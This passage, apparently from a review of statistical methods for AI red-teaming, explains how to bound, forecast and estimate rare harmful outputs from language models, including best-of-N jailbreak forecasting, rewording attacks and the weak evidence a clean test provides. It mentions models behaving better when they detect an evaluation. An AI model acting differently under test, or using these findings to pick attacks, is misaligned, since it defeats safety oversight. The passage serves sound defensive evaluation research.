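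The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible. Suppose one new attack becomes available in every round and the developer needs at least a round to find and fix it. Even if the developer eventually fixes every attack, at least one still works in every round.

The Poisson model gives a similar result. If new failure modes arrive at random at an average of two a month, and each takes three months on average to find and fix, the number not yet fixed settles into a Poisson distribution with a mean of six. The chance that none remains at a given moment is then about 1 in 400, and it stays at that level if testing continues at the same pace. Finding and fixing them twice as fast would cut the mean to three and raise the chance to 5%.

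Testing must also continue at a sufficient level. If the chance of finding a particular attack is 10% in the first round and halves in every later round, as it might when a developer moves testers to the next product, there is an 81% chance that nobody ever finds it.

The second half of the paper describes a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a budget and the attacker then decides how hard to search. In one numerical example, letting the defender pay for faster repair as well as more testing left the chance of a successful attack at 58% but cut the expected time under attack from 0.58 to 0.25 units. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't estimates of real risks.

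The results for Fable 5.1 cast doubt on the assumption that repairs last when developers retrain a model. Majumdar and Chavan propose keeping every confirmed attack and a set of harmless prompts, and requiring each update to block all the attacks and none of the harmless prompts. They built a small version of this check for an input filter, using the proof checker Lean. A developer who ran such checks on every update would learn how often old failures return, but would still need fresh testing to find new ones.

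## What can be concluded when nothing has been found, and what can be forecast instead?

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on how often failures happen. Suppose a red team runs n independent trials, and each has the same unknown probability p of producing a failure. All n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

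1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

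This limit applies to the combined rate of all failure modes, not to their number. One failure mode that affects 1 prompt in 200 has the same rate as 500 failure modes that each affect 1 prompt in 100,000, if those 500 never overlap. In either case, 520 prompts have a 7% chance of revealing no failures.

The promotion time model has its own rule of three. A system gets through testing unbroken with probability exp(−θF(t)), which falls to 5% when θF(t) reaches 3. The 95% upper limit on θ is therefore 3/F(t), which is 6 if testers would have found half of all failure modes by time t and 300 if they would have found only 1%. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 uses the same 3. The probability that no failure mode exists also depends on the prior, as in the earlier gamma example.

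### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing two hypotheses, a riskier model with harm rate p₁ and a safer one with harm rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first divided by its probability under the second:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.1 divides the odds of the riskier model by ten. With 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the riskier model only to 44%.

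Clean results are much stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If the two possible harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold towards 0.5%. The number of prompts needed rises roughly in inverse proportion to the rates, to about 46,000 for rates of 0.01% and 0.005%. In the first case, the clean results only favour 0.5% over 1%, and a model with a 0.5% rate would still give about 5,000 harmful answers to a million such prompts.

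At these higher rates, one harmful answer in 520 is still mildly reassuring. It favors the safer model by a factor of about 7, compared with 14 for no harmful answers, because the riskier model would give about five harmful answers on average and the safer one between two and three.

Kaur extends the formula to any kind of testing by replacing the harm rates with the probabilities that the test breaks an unsafe system and a safe one. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One clean campaign then divides the odds that a system is unsafe by 9 (0.9/0.1). Achieving the same reduction with individual prompts would take about 4,400 clean ones if the harm rates were 0.001 for unsafe systems and 0.0005 for safe ones. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5. The strength of the evidence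 depends on how differently the two kinds of system respond to the test, which the attack success rate alone doesn't measure.

These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. A developer could estimate the first one by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the behaviour. The rate for safe systems is harder to measure because that requires a model everyone agrees is safe. The reference model may also be a poor guide if the system under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation.

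### What counts as one trial

By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second, independent trial would have to start over with a different tester who has no information from the first.

In bounty programmes, the upper limit depends heavily on what counts as one trial. The programme for Claude Fable 5 logged about 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 3 successes per 100,000 attempts, but many of them came from testers developing the same idea. In the first bounty programme for *Constitutional Classifiers*, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak. Treating each participant as one trial gives an upper limit of 1.6% per participant, which is loose. In the public demonstration that followed, 1 participant in 339 found one, and at that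 rate a group of 183 would have a 58% chance of finding none.

Fixed sets of prompts have a milder version of the problem because they often contain many prompts written from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between the results for any two prompts from the same template, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

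Kaur proves that below a certain harm rate, no practical number of independent prompts can provide much reassurance. Suppose the tested model could be either of two models, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the riskier model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that it is the one being tested. The proof does not cover adaptive testers, who might find a rare failure in far fewer attempts than random prompts would need. Kaur calls this the most important open question about the result. Kaur also argues, but does not prove, that adaptive testing could provide less evidence than it seems to, because if a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one cautious policy throughout, further trials mostly observe the same policy again.

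A clean result is also weak evidence about inputs unlike those tested. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

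### From past tests to future tasks

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated pattern of use. A simple version starts with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean tasks, the probability that the next m are also clean is

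(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With a uniform prior on the failure rate, after 520 clean tasks the chance that the next 520 are clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next million are clean is 0.05%. The million-task forecast depends almost entirely on the prior, because a uniform prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this sensitivity by using a set of priors and reporting the range of answers. Their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover AI agents whose earlier actions affect later ones.

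### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can learn more from a test that found no failures by measuring how likely each query was to produce one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. It uses the highest elicitation probability in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

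The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Higher scores mean higher risk. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Since one query in n should exceed the score at which S is 1/n, the forecast for the riskiest of n queries is

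ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast probability rises with n, and −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000. A test with one answer to each of those 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4 in size, and shrinking it by a third for each further tenfold increase gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

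The main experiments used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested two Claude models and their base models. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes tested, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close.

The average error across those sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these larger errors probably involved probabilities too small to matter, because the average absolute error was under 0.02. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk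 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and looked for a revealing keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts of whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct in 75% of cases.

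Jones and colleagues always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They did not test attackers who change their queries in response to the model, or deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test.

### Measuring very small probabilities

An elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of answers to measure by direct sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, need far fewer because they sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They make the copy by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then correct for the change by weighting each answer. This is called importance sampling. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

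(1/k) Σ hᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if a judge model labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy gives it. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the copy 1 time in 5. In 500 samples, the original would probably give no harmful answers. The copy would give about 100, with an average weight P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ) of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

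Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct samples also show that testing each request once can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer.

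Judge errors could inflate the 74% figure. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would produce an apparent failure on 63% of requests. But the judge used for the 74% figure found failures on only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its errors probably don't explain most of that figure.

Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for whichever of 25 rewordings was most likely to produce a harmful answer. Direct sampling could not have checked the smaller estimate, since 10,000 answers would almost certainly include no harmful ones. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems.

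Importance sampling can overestimate or underestimate the true probability of a harmful answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate a lower limit that can't exceed it. They search for distinct harmful answers to one prompt and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Any harmful answers they miss would only raise the total. If the judge is right, a limit above zero proves that the model can fail on that prompt. If the search finds no harmful answer, the limit stays at zero.

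The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any example of one. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was independently active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. The centre reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

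### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker can also send variations of the same harmful request until one works. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of requests that such an attacker would eventually get answered. Its method, SABER, assumes that each request has its own fixed success probability per attempt, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β.

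Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts. For large N, it is approximately

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The parameter α is small when many requests have very low success probabilities, and the share then falls slowly. Feng and colleagues estimate α from the number of successes in n attempts on each request. Their best version starts from the share U(n) that was still unanswered in the test:

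U(N) = U(n) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests are unanswered after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is 16% after 1,000 attempts.

The test of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two target models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests that would be answered within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points for a baseline that treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, and so assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. For example, when an attack called ADV-LLM targeted GPT-4.1-mini, the true share was 75.2%, while SABER forecast 74.3% and the baseline 63.4%.

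The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Random changes to a prompt's letters succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but had succeeded on more requests by the fifteenth.

A Beta distribution gives zero probability to requests that can never succeed, so SABER's survival curve always falls to zero, while the promotion time curve levels off at exp(−θ). In the example, SABER's forecast is that only 1% of requests will remain unanswered after a million attempts. If the model would always refuse 10% of them, at least 10% would remain unanswered, and the first 100 attempts might show little sign of the error. The published tests mostly extrapolate by a factor of ten or less, where this difference between the curves matters less.

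### Why forecasts run low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse what can go wrong when the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues extrapolates to a larger deployment. They divide the error into three main parts:

- Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may help to explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.
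- If the true curve bends away from the straight line at high scores, the forecast may be too high or too low.
- If deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked, the forecast is too low.

Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred. The highest test scores would all come from ordinary prompts, so the fitted line would describe only those. Fitting the line more carefully can't correct this if scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

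Schwarzer and Niekum also tested forecasts on real user prompts that a public data set had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. A bend in the curve could also cause these errors, so they don't prove that a rare kind of prompt was responsible.

They propose training the model itself to make the forecasts more accurate. In each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. They block adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. In one run without this safeguard, and with the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability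 rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. The most dangerous kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 therefore had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had about a 94% chance of containing at least one. One kind of training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, while training that simply lowered the risk reduced it less than sixfold. Both kinds reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

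The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, in which an agent had to avoid traps on a grid. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold, and ordinary training for higher reward reduced it 15-fold. When the researchers also corrected both sets of forecasts using past errors, the reductions were 52-fold with the new training and 26-fold with ordinary training.

These experiments included the rare kind of input in training. A developer can't include a kind of attack in training without having encountered it, so the method is better suited to known kinds of failure that small tests often miss than to failure modes nobody has imagined.

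### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion time model | First-discovery times from many comparable systems, including unbroken ones, and an assumed form for F | Average number of failure modes, and the chance that a system has none |
| Rule of three | A number of independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate for similar inputs |
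| Likelihood ratio (Kaur) | A clean result, and the chances that the test breaks safe and unsafe systems | How far to shift the odds that a system is unsafe |
| Straight-line forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Elicitation probabilities for hundreds of queries or more | Highest elicitation probability in a larger deployment |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and a reliable judge | Probability of a harmful answer to one query |
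| SABER (Feng and colleagues) | Repeated attempts on a set of harmful requests | Share of requests answered within N attempts |
| Training for predictable failure (Schwarzer and Niekum) | Ability to retrain the model, and large sets of scored inputs | An altered model whose highest risks are easier to forecast |

Only the promotion time model estimates the number of failure modes or the chance that none exists. The other methods estimate rates and probabilities, so they can work with a single system. The Good–Turing share of singletons can too, once users have reported some failures.

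Forecasts of rates are also easier to check. A developer can forecast the highest elicitation probability among next month's queries and compare it with the result, whereas no one can compare an estimate of 30 undiscovered failure modes with the true number.

A developer can also measure how badly a forecast fails on unfamiliar attacks by leaving whole families of attacks out of the test. Schwarzer and Niekum did this in the password experiment. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts came from the others, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.
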